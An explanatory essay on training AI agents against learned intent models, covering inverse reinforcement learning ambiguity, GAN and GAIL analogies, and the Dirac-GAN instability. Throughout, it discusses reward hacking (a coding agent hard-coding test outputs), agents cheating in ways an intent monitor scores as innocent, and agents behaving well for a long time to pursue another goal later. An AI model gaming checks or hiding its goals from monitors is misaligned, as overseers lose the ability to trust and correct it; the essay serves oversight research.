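# Instability when agents are trained against learned models of their own intent

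## How an agent is trained against a model of its own intent

An intent penalty is an amount that a developer subtracts from an AI agent's training reward when a second learned model, the intent model, infers that the agent is pursuing an unwanted goal. The intent model bases this inference on the agent's behavior or on its activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. The idea comes from AI safety research on oversight. A developer who grades only results cannot distinguish an agent that does the task honestly from one that earns the same grade by cheating, but an estimate of the agent's goal might separate them. Training changes the agent, however, so an intent model fitted to an early version may be wrong about a later one. If the developer keeps retraining the intent model to keep up, the two networks learn from each other, and other systems with this arrangement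 have a reputation among machine-learning researchers for being hard to control.

### Reward, policy and penalty

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It takes an action and receives a number (the reward), and a training algorithm then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the language model as the policy, the text so far as the situation, and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. Most language tasks lack an obvious reward. A chess program can be rewarded for winning, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers often train another network to supply the reward.

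An intent penalty adds a term to that number:

r_total = r_task − λ·c(ĝ)

Here r_task is the ordinary reward for the task, ĝ is the goal that the intent model infers, c scores how unwanted that goal is, and λ is the penalty weight, which sets how much the score counts against success at the task. Training then runs in a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy and produces a batch of trajectories, which are records of the situations it met and the actions it took.
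2. The training program fits the intent model to those trajectories, or to the activations that the policy network computed while producing them.
3. The intent model outputs an inferred goal for each trajectory, and the program computes the penalty and subtracts it from the task reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy toward higher total reward, and the loop returns to the first step.

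As an example with invented numbers, suppose a coding agent earns a task reward of 1 when its program passes the tests. It can cheat by writing code that recognizes the test inputs, which always works, or it can attempt the problem honestly, which works half the time. Without a penalty, cheating earns 1 and honest work averages 0.5. Now suppose the intent model gives cheating an unwantedness score of 0.8 and honest work a score of 0.1, and λ is 2. Cheating then earns 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and honest work averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so training favors honest work. Any λ above about 0.71 is enough to reverse the order. But if the agent can cheat in a way that the intent model also scores at 0.1, it earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, more than either of the other options, because the formula contains the inferred goal ĝ and has no term for the actual one.

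Fitting the intent model, the second step of the loop, is harder than it looks. One way to do it is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behavior. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as a shift from how an expert acts to why, and *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) lists inferring an agent's intentions among its uses. The method needs no labels, but many reward functions can explain the same behavior equally well. *IR³* (2026), which presents a system for reconstructing the reward behind a language model's behavior, acknowledges this ambiguity. The alternative is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as deception directly from the activations. A probe needs labeled examples, and someone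 has to decide what the right labels are.

### Relaxed adversarial training

Proposals of this general kind date back to at least 2020, when *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compared two ways of overseeing a model during training. In intermittent oversight, a human who can consult the model itself and inspect its internals with tools periodically checks for deceptive or catastrophic behavior. Relaxed adversarial training makes the check part of the training signal by training the model jointly on its ordinary objective and on reducing the probability of catastrophe that the overseer assigns to it. It is called "relaxed" because the adversary only has to describe inputs on which the model would misbehave, while in ordinary adversarial training it must produce a concrete one. The requirement is relaxed because some dangerous inputs, such as events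 that have not happened yet, are impossible to write down in advance.

Hubinger's argument for training on the signal is that an occasional check may come too late, since the model may already have become deceptive during training and could obscure its reasoning before the overseer looks. A penalty that acts throughout training might prevent deception from forming. The argument against is that the model may overfit the oversight signal, so that its internals pass inspection without meeting the condition the inspection was meant to check. Hubinger leaves open which effect is stronger, and makes the choice between training on the signal and checking occasionally depend largely on whether training against the overseer makes models more or less transparent. The disagreement is still roughly about that question, although there is now experimental data on it.

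### Frozen, refreshed and concurrent intent models

Developers choose how often the second step of the loop runs. A frozen intent model stays fixed throughout training. A refreshed one is retrained at intervals, say after every thousand policy updates. A concurrent one updates continually, along with the policy. The refreshed variant becomes the concurrent one as the interval shrinks.

The most familiar learned reward comes from the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Sun and van der Schaar describe it, developers train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have ranked, freeze it, and then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for straying too far from a reference model. The reward model predicts human preference rather than intent, but a frozen intent penalty would otherwise work the same way. By contrast, *Inverse RL Helps Align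 AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a discriminator to tell a language model's responses from human demonstrations, uses the discriminator's output as reward, and tests what happens when developers keep refitting the discriminator online.

A frozen model of intent was trained on earlier behavior, so the policy can start behaving in ways that the model judges unreliably, and nothing will correct those judgments. Refitting the model supplies current data, but it also changes the reward while the policy is still learning it, and the previous penalty has already shaped the behavior in the new data.

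When a penalty is computed from activations, "frozen" can refer to the probe that reads them or to the model that produces them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies a penalty with nearly the same form as the one above, a task objective plus λ times a violation score that a reader computes from activations. Its violations are concepts such as harmful content, where an intent penalty would use goals. The activations can come from the policy under training, from a frozen copy of the initial policy, or from a separate model that processes the policy's text. Only the last two models can stay fixed during training. If a probe with fixed weights reads the current policy, its inputs still shift at every update.

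Fel and colleagues also split the effect of such a penalty into two parts. Training can make low-scoring trajectories more likely, which changes what the agent does. If the training algorithm passes gradients back through the score, it can also alter the activations so that the same text receives a lower score. Developers can block this second route by treating the score as a constant, which leaves the first. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tries both approaches with frozen monitors, using them in some runs to adjust the reward and in others as a direct penalty on the training loss. The monitors still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of cheating responses after training with the adjusted reward, but none after training with the direct penalty.

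### The generative adversarial network

The best-studied systems in which one network trains against another that is itself learning are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. One network, the generator, turns random noise into samples, for instance images of faces. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real images and generated ones and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that image x is real. The 2014 paper compares the pair to counterfeiters and police who improve under each other's pressure. Both networks act on a single quantity, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

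min over G, max over D: E_data[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

The first term is large when the discriminator assigns high probability to real images, and the second is large when it assigns low probability to generated ones. In practice, the two networks take turns training. Goodfellow and colleagues allow several discriminator steps per generator step, but used one in their experiments because it required the least computation. This is called a concurrent scheme in the terminology of intent models.

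Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon (2016) presented in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applies the same game to behavior. A policy takes the place of the generator, and recorded demonstrations by an expert take the place of the real images. The discriminator receives a pair (s, a), a situation and the action taken in it, and estimates the probability that the pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon's own notation has D as the probability that the pair came from the policy, so their formulas look reversed.) The objective becomes:

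min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))]

where π is the policy. The full version also includes a bonus for randomness in the policy, which Ho and Ermon switched on for only one of their nine tasks.

A short calculation gives the best possible discriminator. Write p_expert for how often the expert produces a given pair and p_policy for how often the policy does. The pair then contributes p_expert·log D + p_policy·log(1 − D) to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_expert/D = p_policy/(1 − D), and hence

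D* = p_expert/(p_expert + p_policy)

A pair that the expert produces four times as often as the policy gets D* = 0.8. The formula includes p_policy, so even a perfect discriminator goes out of date as soon as the policy changes. When the policy matches the expert exactly, D* equals ½ everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved, for the GAN version, that this match is the only global optimum and that training reaches it if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the generator's distribution improves in small steps. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The proof also assumes that training adjusts the generator's distribution directly, whereas real training adjusts network weights. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their 2014 paper.

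The policy still needs a reward, and two formulas are common. GAIL uses −log(1 − D). Fu and colleagues use log D − log(1 − D), which at the optimal discriminator is simply the logarithm of p_expert/p_policy. With natural logarithms the two behave like this:

| How often the expert produces the pair, relative to the policy | D* | −log(1 − D*) | log D* − log(1 − D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as often | 0.8 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
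| Equally often | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A quarter as often | 0.2 | 0.22 | −1.39 |

Both columns rank the pairs in the same order, but every entry in the GAIL column is positive. An agent trained on that reward receives a positive amount at every step whatever it does, so it can increase its total by making the episode last longer. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents for their comparison. This reward did much better than the alternatives on tasks where episodes could end early and longer survival went with better performance. The advantage disappeared once they corrected for episode length, and they concluded that much of the apparent imitation came from the sign of the reward. An intent penalty that can only subtract from the reward has the opposite bias. If the developer applies it at every step, an agent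 can reduce its total penalty by finishing early or giving up.

GAIL works, at least on the tasks Ho and Ermon chose, which were physics simulations ranging from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. It matched the expert on the humanoid task, while simply copying the expert's actions never got past 60% of the expert's performance.

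### Where the loops match and where they differ

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) breaks adversarial imitation into three repeating steps: run the policy, train the discriminator to estimate the ratio of expert to policy behavior, and convert that ratio into a reward that updates the policy. The intent-penalty loop has the same steps. Inferring ĝ corresponds to estimating the ratio, and the scoring rule c and λ together correspond to the conversion. The parts correspond as follows, where "anchor data" means examples whose trusted labels do not depend on the current policy.

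| Part | GAN | GAIL | Intent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that produces | Generator | Policy | Policy |
| Network that judges | Discriminator | Discriminator | Intent model |
| What it judges | Images or other samples | Situation–action pairs | Behavior or activations |
| Fixed reference | Real samples | Expert demonstrations | Anchor data, if the developer has any |
| Training signal | Gradient through the discriminator | Reward computed from D | Task reward minus λ·c(ĝ) |
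| Where training would ideally settle | D = ½ everywhere | D = ½ everywhere | Wanted goals and an accurate intent model |

The row on training signals relates to the two routes that Fel and colleagues distinguish. A GAN's generator learns from gradients that pass through the discriminator, much as a policy does when gradients pass through a probe into its activations. GAIL's policy receives only a numerical reward. An intent penalty on activations can therefore resemble either system, depending on whether the code passes gradients through the probe, which an outside observer might never notice.

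A deeper difference is that labels are harder to get for an intent model than for a discriminator. The training program records whether each example came from the expert or the policy, so it can label every new batch for the discriminator, however strange the policy becomes. Nobody has a similar record of what a new policy is really trying to do. A developer who refits an intent model must get labels from people or anchor data, or use inverse reinforcement learning and accept its ambiguity.

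Training against an intent model may be better than GAIL in another respect. GAIL's two networks are trained to push the same quantity in opposite directions, and if the policy succeeds completely, the discriminator has no difference left to detect. Fu and colleagues point out that it is then useless as a reward, since it outputs 0.5 for everything. The objectives of an intent model and a policy don't inherently conflict. If the agent's goals are acceptable and the model identifies them correctly, the penalty is small and there is little pressure on either network to change. The conflict arises when an unwanted goal earns more reward on the task, as cheating did in the coding example. But a developer would also see a small penalty if the agent had kept its unwanted goal and the intent model no longer detected it.

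### How much direct evidence there is

Researchers have barely tested the full concurrent scheme, in which an intent model infers goals, updates along with the policy and sets a penalty based on what it infers. The closest comparison is probably an experiment on harmful output by Fel and colleagues. They rewarded a language model using a fixed direction in the activations of a frozen copy of the initial model, and compared this with using continually updated probes. At equal usefulness, the model trained with the frozen reader produced less harmful output and was easier to monitor. This counts against concurrent updating, but harmfulness is largely visible in the text itself, whereas a goal often is not. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* reports evidence that leans the other way, since refitting the discriminator online suppressed an exploit that a language model had found involving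 the length of its responses.

Neither experiment inferred a goal, so predictions about the concurrent scheme have to rely partly on comparisons with GANs and adversarial imitation, which researchers have trained, and seen fail, for about a decade. Chirra and colleagues report that adversarial imitation methods are "often considered unstable" and trace this reputation to the minimax objective the methods share with GANs. An intent penalty shares that objective only in part, so each of those failures has to be checked against the differences in labels and incentives before it is used as a prediction.

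## Inferring goals from behavior, and why the answer is ambiguous

When nobody can label an agent's goals directly, the intent model has to infer them from behavior by inverse reinforcement learning. This method gives ambiguous answers, which limits what an intent penalty can do.

### From behavior to reward

Most current methods use maximum-entropy inference, which assumes that an agent chooses better actions more often but not always. For a language model, the formula follows from the usual training objective. Training starts from a baseline policy π₀ and looks for a policy π that earns a high reward R without moving far from the baseline:

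maximize over π: E_π[R(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving away. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, gives

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

or π ∝ π₀·exp(R/β) for short. Training multiplies the baseline probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. An observer who can sample from both policies can take logarithms and run the formula in reverse:

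R(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

An observer can estimate the log ratio from behavior, but not Z(x), because computing Z(x) requires the reward the observer is trying to infer. Suppose β is 1, the baseline gives each of two responses to a prompt with probability 0.5, and the trained model gives them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The log ratios are 0.47 and −0.92. Rewards of 0.47 and −0.92 explain this shift, but so do 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100. The behavior determines only the difference between the two rewards, 1.39. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *IR³* that, for their method, two rewards fit equally well if and only if they differ by an amount that depends on the prompt alone.

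This ambiguity does little harm if the inferred reward is only used to rank responses to the same prompt, since the agent doesn't choose its prompts. But it matters for a penalty that applies above a fixed threshold, because the same score may mean different things on different prompts.

The ambiguity grows when an agent takes several actions in a row. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, goes through a result that econometricians and machine-learning researchers reached separately. Take any reward r(s,a) for action a in situation s, pick any function Φ of the situation, and define

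r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The added terms cancel along a trajectory until only the value of Φ at the start is left, and the agent can't influence that. So r and r′ produce the same policy. The theorem also runs the other way: two rewards that produce the same policy must differ by a term of this form, and no amount of data from that policy can narrow it down further.

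This ambiguity can be a problem for an intent model. Suppose a coding agent acquires access credentials while completing its task. One reward function that explains its behavior rewards only finishing the task. Now let Φ be −1 whenever the agent holds the credentials and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.99. The new reward function adds 0.99 when the agent acquires the credentials, subtracts 0.01 for each step it keeps them, and subtracts 1 when it gives them up or the episode ends. After discounting, these amounts cancel exactly. If an intent model settled on this second function, its output would be that the agent likes acquiring credentials for their own sake, and nothing in the agent's behavior would contradict it.

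Econometricians handle the problem by fixing the reward of one action in every situation in advance. In Kang's example, a model of when to replace bus engines, the analyst specifies the cost of replacement instead of estimating it. The policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor then determine all the other rewards. Doing the same for the coding agent by giving waiting a reward of zero in every situation would select the reward that ignores credentials. But this choice is a convention, and it would hide the fact that the agent valued the credentials if it really did.

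### Two goals with the same training data

The two rewards in the credentials example lead to the same behavior as long as the agent's environment stays the same. The ambiguity is worse in situations the data don't cover. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in its setting, behavior identifies a reward only up to the Φ terms and arbitrary changes to the reward for behavior the expert never shows.

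Suppose the coding agent can either solve a problem honestly or hard-code the expected outputs. The baseline does each half the time, honest solutions always work, and β is 0.5. The agent's goal might be to write a correct program or to make the tests pass. In training, the tests are thorough, so hard-coding fails them. Outside training, the agent gets tasks with only two visible tests, which hard-coding passes.

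| Goal | Reward in training, honest / hard-coded | Chance of honest work in training | Reward with two visible tests, honest / hard-coded | Chance of honest work there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1 / 0 | 88% | 1 / 0 | 88% |
| Passing tests | 1 / 0 | 88% | 1 / 1 | 50% |

Both goals give every training trajectory the same probability. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely will still think so after a million trajectories. If an intent model has to name one goal, its choice will come from its architecture, its random starting weights or a built-in preference for simple rewards. A few tasks with weak tests would quickly distinguish the goals, but someone would have to think to include them.

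This happens in practice, even when a network learns from the true rewards and doesn't have to infer them from behavior, as inverse reinforcement learning does. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network on the true rewards from a grid world where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block. The network learned to output 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise, which works because the agent covers the block when it arrives. When they removed the block from the picture, the network predicted a reward close to 1 even though the agent hadn't reached a goal.

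The mistake was surprisingly hard to detect from the agent's behavior. Michaud and colleagues built a second grid with two goal blocks, where the network's outputs were badly wrong, but an agent trained on those outputs earned almost the same true reward as one trained on the correct function. They point out that adding an object that destroyed goal blocks would expose the difference, since an agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to it, but they did not test this.

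Behavior also depends on beliefs, which makes goals harder to infer. An agent that walks to an empty shop may want something from the shop and wrongly believe that it is open, or may just like the walk. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is far more than any training log contains. They prove that even then, every system has at least one description, possibly trivial, as an agent acting optimally on some goal and beliefs, and in general it has many. Their framework does not try to separate the agent's goal from its beliefs about its environment. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent knows how its environment works, which removes some of the ambiguity only if the assumption is true.

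### Wrong assumptions about the agent

In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans explain how errors in such assumptions lead to false conclusions about what an agent values. An observer can be wrong about which actions the agent can take, what information it has, or how far ahead it is planning. If the observer thinks an agent could have taken some action when it couldn't, the agent will seem to dislike that action. For example, if a coding agent never runs the full test suite because its time limit is too short, an intent model that doesn't account for the limit would infer that the agent avoids being tested.

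In one worked example of procrastination, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last possible day. After six days of waiting, a model that assumes she is rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she then finishes it, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares ends up barely higher than at the start. A model that allows for the possibility that Alice overweights the present never assigns a high probability to her not caring, even though it is given the same observations.

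Long-term plans cause a different problem. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts their behavior correctly 99% of the time. A model that has the goal right but makes small errors about how the work leads to it can easily score lower, in which case training for predictive accuracy would choose the wrong model. A more detailed model might avoid this mistake, since a person working toward a goal may do boring work in a recognizably different way from someone who enjoys it. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but doubt it can be relied on. They cite language modeling, where models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models built on grammatical structure.

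The 99-day case is the worrying one for oversight. To any model scored on predicting an agent's actions, an agent that behaves well for a long time in order to do something else later will look very much like one that likes behaving well.

### IR³

*IR³* is probably the most complete attempt so far to infer what a trained language model is pursuing and then penalize the bad parts. Beigi and colleagues tested it on models that they had trained themselves, with five known reward models, so that they could compare the reconstructed reward with the real one. The baseline was Llama-2-7B after ordinary fine-tuning. The procedure runs as follows:

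1. For each prompt, the program collects one response from the trained model and four from the baseline, and a new network learns to pick out the trained model's response. The network gives each response a score, and the probability of picking a response is the exponential of its score divided by the sum over all five. Z(x) is the same for all five, so it cancels, which spares the program an impossible sum over every response the model could give. The scores are the reconstructed reward.
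2. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the reward network's last internal layer into a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any response. The final score is a weighted sum of that layer, so the reward splits into a sum of contributions from individual features.
3. The developers supply examples of responses that they know to be cheating. The program flags any feature whose contribution on those examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal.
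4. The flagged features add up to an inferred cheating reward, R_hack, and the rest to R_clean. In the variant closest to an intent penalty, the model then trains further on R_clean − η·R_hack, where η sets the strength of the penalty.

The reconstructed reward was a good match for the known reward, with a Spearman correlation (a measure of how well two rankings agree) of 0.81 to 0.89 across the five reward models. The abstract gives only the highest figure, 0.89. Beigi and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of the baseline on the reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred this new model's answers to those of the original trained model between 45.8% and 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This is a demanding test of whether the reward explains the behavior, but any reward that fits the behavior equally well would also pass, so the result can't show that the method found the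 right one.

The flagged features were often easy to interpret. In a model that had learned to pad its answers, 22 features fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. When used to detect three kinds of cheating, the size of R_hack reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen cheating response scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The original reward and simple rules such as response length scored between 0.58 and 0.79.

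The penalty on cheating features also worked. In a test with both a proxy reward and a true one, Beigi and colleagues measured how far the proxy overstated the true reward. The gap was 1.86 with standard training, 0.62 when the cheating features were left out of the reward, and 0.41 when they were penalized, so the penalty itself helped. The true reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38. In a separate test on overcautious models, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model became slightly more reliable at refusing harmful ones.

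These are strong results for an inferred penalty, but they owe much to the labeled examples in the third step. The inference finds features that training rewarded, but only the labels mark padding as worse than helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues estimate that the system needs about 100 to 500 examples for each kind of cheating, and they acknowledge that collecting them requires already knowing what the cheating looks like. The system also runs only after training has finished, inferring once and then penalizing with a frozen model. Beigi and colleagues call putting the inference inside the training loop an open challenge.

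### Narrowing the candidates

If many rewards fit the data, one approach is to look for data that rule more of them out. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning from Failures*, using pairs of responses, one from a model trained to avoid toxic language and one from its baseline. Their method, failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward estimate ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally. They prove that the stricter requirements on these pairs leave a smaller set of acceptable rewards. When they trained a model on the resulting reward, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% when training on a reward from standard inference and 4% when training on the true reward.

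A smaller set of candidate rewards, however, is an improvement only if it still contains the true one, and some near-ties are real ties. Patel and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. The version that found its failures without labels was the best at classifying responses, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.802 against 0.760 for ordinary maximum-entropy inference, but its inferred reward was further from the true reward, at a distance of 0.822 against 0.709. Patel and colleagues write that this version had the lowest distance, but in their table the lowest, 0.628, belongs to a version that used true toxicity labels to find its failures. Without labels, then, the change improved predictions but made the inferred reward worse, as Steinhardt and Evans warned could happen.

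*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, also from pairs of responses by a detoxified model and its baseline. It represents each response o by a list of numbers φ(o) from a language model's internal states and assumes the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(o). The weights θ start with a broad bell-shaped prior. The probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards, and Bayes' rule turns the observed pairs into a posterior, the updated distribution over θ. A wide posterior means many rewards still fit the observed pairs.

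Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured the posterior's width by the log-determinant of its covariance, which is roughly the logarithm of the volume it occupies. For a model with a billion parameters, this was −196 after inference in a single round and −897 after five rounds, so the five-round posterior was far narrower. Accuracy on pairs was nearly the same (76.0% and 75.2%), so a reader could not tell from accuracy alone that the single-round result was much less certain.

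In the experiment most useful for intent penalties, Bou and colleagues then trained a language model on a single reward estimate from each round, the average of that round's posterior. The first round's posterior was wide, and the model learned to exploit its average by producing fragments such as "Edit. And" that avoided toxic words. With the averages from later rounds, when the posterior was narrower, the model wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

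The width of the posterior can also flag individual responses as suspect. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords to mimic a misleading shortcut, the variance of the inferred reward identified the affected outputs with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88. An ordinary toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, close to chance, and the average inferred reward scored in between. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a response's distance from the training data. This high correlation is partly to be expected, because in a model with linear rewards the variance is itself close to a measure of distance.

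A more basic limit is that the posterior covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. Enough varied pairs will eventually determine the weights, so the posterior will narrow whether or not the true reward has this form. If the features don't distinguish "correct program" from "passing tests", the posterior can become very narrow without showing which of the two is rewarded. Bou and colleagues list the linear form and the dependence on features among their limitations. The warning works best on inputs that look unfamiliar, but an agent with an unwanted goal may look entirely familiar until it has an opportunity to act on that goal.

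### When the agent is still learning

All of these methods assume that the observed agent has finished learning, or nearly so. An intent model inside a training loop is applied to an agent that still makes mistakes, and it can easily infer a preference from a mistake. A coding agent that accidentally breaks a test early in training looks, for the moment, like one that broke it on purpose.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, work out how much an observer can recover in this case. They first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall compared with the best possible choice shrinks to zero over time. The observer can find the best action simply by assuming that the learner prefers whatever it did last. But for any method of inferring the whole reward, there is some no-regret learner on which the total error keeps growing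 in proportion to time, so the average error doesn't shrink to zero. This happens because a learner that has settled on its best action stops revealing anything about the others.

How an agent ranks the options it doesn't choose may matter for an intent penalty. Two coding agents may both settle on honest work because it scores best under the current tests, although one ranks cheating second and the other ranks it last. The difference would appear only when honest work stopped scoring best, and an observer watching a no-regret learner has no guarantee of detecting it sooner.

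Abdel Sadek and colleagues get better results for a learner that follows the maximum-entropy rule, choosing each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated reward. Such a learner never stops trying the worse actions, and how often it tries them shows how it ranks them. If its estimates converge to the true reward, an observer can recover that reward, up to a constant, by counting actions. Randomness in the policy therefore makes goals easier to infer, and a developer who trains it away loses some of that information.

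Another approach infers an agent's goals from how its policy changes as it learns. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that each update moves the policy's parameters in the direction that most increases expected reward, and search for the reward weights that best explain the observed changes. In a grid world with accurate gradients, a single update was enough to recover the weights. The method also found usable rewards for two simulated robots, although Ramponi and colleagues skipped the first ten updates because they were too noisy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows the learner's learning rate and that the rate is small. A developer training their own agent would know both the rate and the policy's parameters.

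The developer would also already know the answer, because the updates in an intent-penalty loop follow r_total, the task reward minus the penalty, and the developer wrote r_total. The developer wants to know which goal the policy has picked up from that training, and this may differ from r_total in situations that training did not cover. The correlations in *IR³* have the same limitation, because they compare the reconstructed reward with the reward used in training. They show that the method can recover a training signal from behavior, but nobody in these experiments planted a different goal in the model and checked whether the method found it.

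These results also assume that the learner's true reward stays fixed while it learns, which is not the case under a refreshed or concurrent intent model.

### What a penalty on one estimate would do

The two coding agents, one whose goal is correct programs and one whose goal is passing tests, behave identically on thoroughly tested tasks, so an intent model that uses only behavior must infer the same goal for both. An intent penalty might subtract 2 for the goal of passing tests and nothing for the goal of correct programs. If the model infers "passing tests", both agents lose 2, even though one of them doesn't have that goal. If it infers "correct programs", neither loses anything, and the unwanted goal goes unpunished. Either way, the penalty doesn't favor one goal over the other.

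Using the whole posterior reduces the error but does not remove it. If the two goals were equally likely, both agents would lose 1. The posterior's advantage is that it can show the developer that the goal is still uncertain, as long as both goals are among the candidates, and so prompt a test on tasks where the goals lead to different behavior. With a single estimate, the developer cannot see this uncertainty, and the agent trains against whichever goal the model happened to pick.

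Penalizing an agent for a single inferred goal is therefore likely to punish some innocent goals and miss some unwanted ones that fit the same data, even if the intent model predicts the agent's behavior almost perfectly. The errors should be worst for goals that lead to different behavior only in rare situations, and smallest where developers already have labeled examples of the behavior they want to prevent, as Beigi and colleagues did.

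## Why the agent and the learned model can chase each other

An agent's goals can be ambiguous even if its behavior never changes. When a developer keeps refitting the intent model during training, each new penalty also changes the behavior that the model is fitted to next, and this process is not guaranteed to converge.

Training may fail to settle even when there is an equilibrium, meaning a policy and an intent model that neither side's training would change. Padala and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, treat the existence of an equilibrium and convergence to it as separate problems. A network training alone moves downhill on a fixed loss surface, and small enough steps usually bring it to a low point. When two networks train against each other, every step by one changes the other's loss surface, so both can keep moving downhill without reaching a low point.

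### The Dirac-GAN

The simplest example is the Dirac-GAN, which Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin introduced in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018). All of its real data sit at the single point 0. The generator has one parameter, θ, and always outputs the number θ. The discriminator also has one parameter, ψ, and gives each point x the score ψx, where a higher score means that the point is more likely to be generated. The objective is

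L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0)

with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) for the original GAN. Training moves θ to lower L and ψ to raise it. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator gives every point the same score.

The gradient field, which gives the direction of training at each point, is

dθ/dt = −f′(θψ)·ψ
dψ/dt = f′(θψ)·θ

Since f′ is always positive, θ moves opposite to the sign of ψ, and ψ moves with the sign of θ. Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The generator's output is too high, so ψ rises, and a positive ψ brings θ down toward 0. But ψ is at its largest when θ reaches 0, so it pushes θ below 0. ψ then starts to fall, but θ keeps falling until ψ drops below 0. With infinitely small steps, the rate of change of θ² + ψ² is 2θ·(−f′ψ) + 2ψ·(f′θ) = 0, so the pair moves around a circle forever.

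Training converges locally if it reaches the equilibrium from every starting point close enough to it. The usual test for stability approximates the gradient field near the equilibrium as linear and computes the eigenvalues of its Jacobian matrix. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which a small disturbance grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative), and the imaginary part gives the speed at which it rotates. For the Dirac-GAN, the Jacobian has zeros on the diagonal and −f′(0) and f′(0) off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are ±f′(0)i, which have no real part, so in this approximation a disturbance rotates without shrinking. For the original GAN, f′(0) is 0.5, so the eigenvalues are ±0.5i.

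Real training takes finite steps, which makes things worse. If both parameters update simultaneously, each step follows a tangent to the circle and lands slightly outside it. Near the equilibrium, a step of size η multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²f′(0)²). At η = 0.1 this factor is about 1.00125, so the distance grows by 17% over a full turn of about 126 steps. Reducing the step size to 0.01 cuts the growth to about 1.6% per turn. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance increases for every step size and every starting point other than the equilibrium.

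Updating the two parameters in turn, as GAN code often does, removes the growth at ordinary step sizes. The eigenvalues of the update then have an absolute value of 1, and in Mescheder and colleagues' simulation the pair circled in a stable cycle. Taking several discriminator steps for each generator step only speeds up the rotation. Using different learning rates for the two parameters didn't produce convergence in their experiments either.

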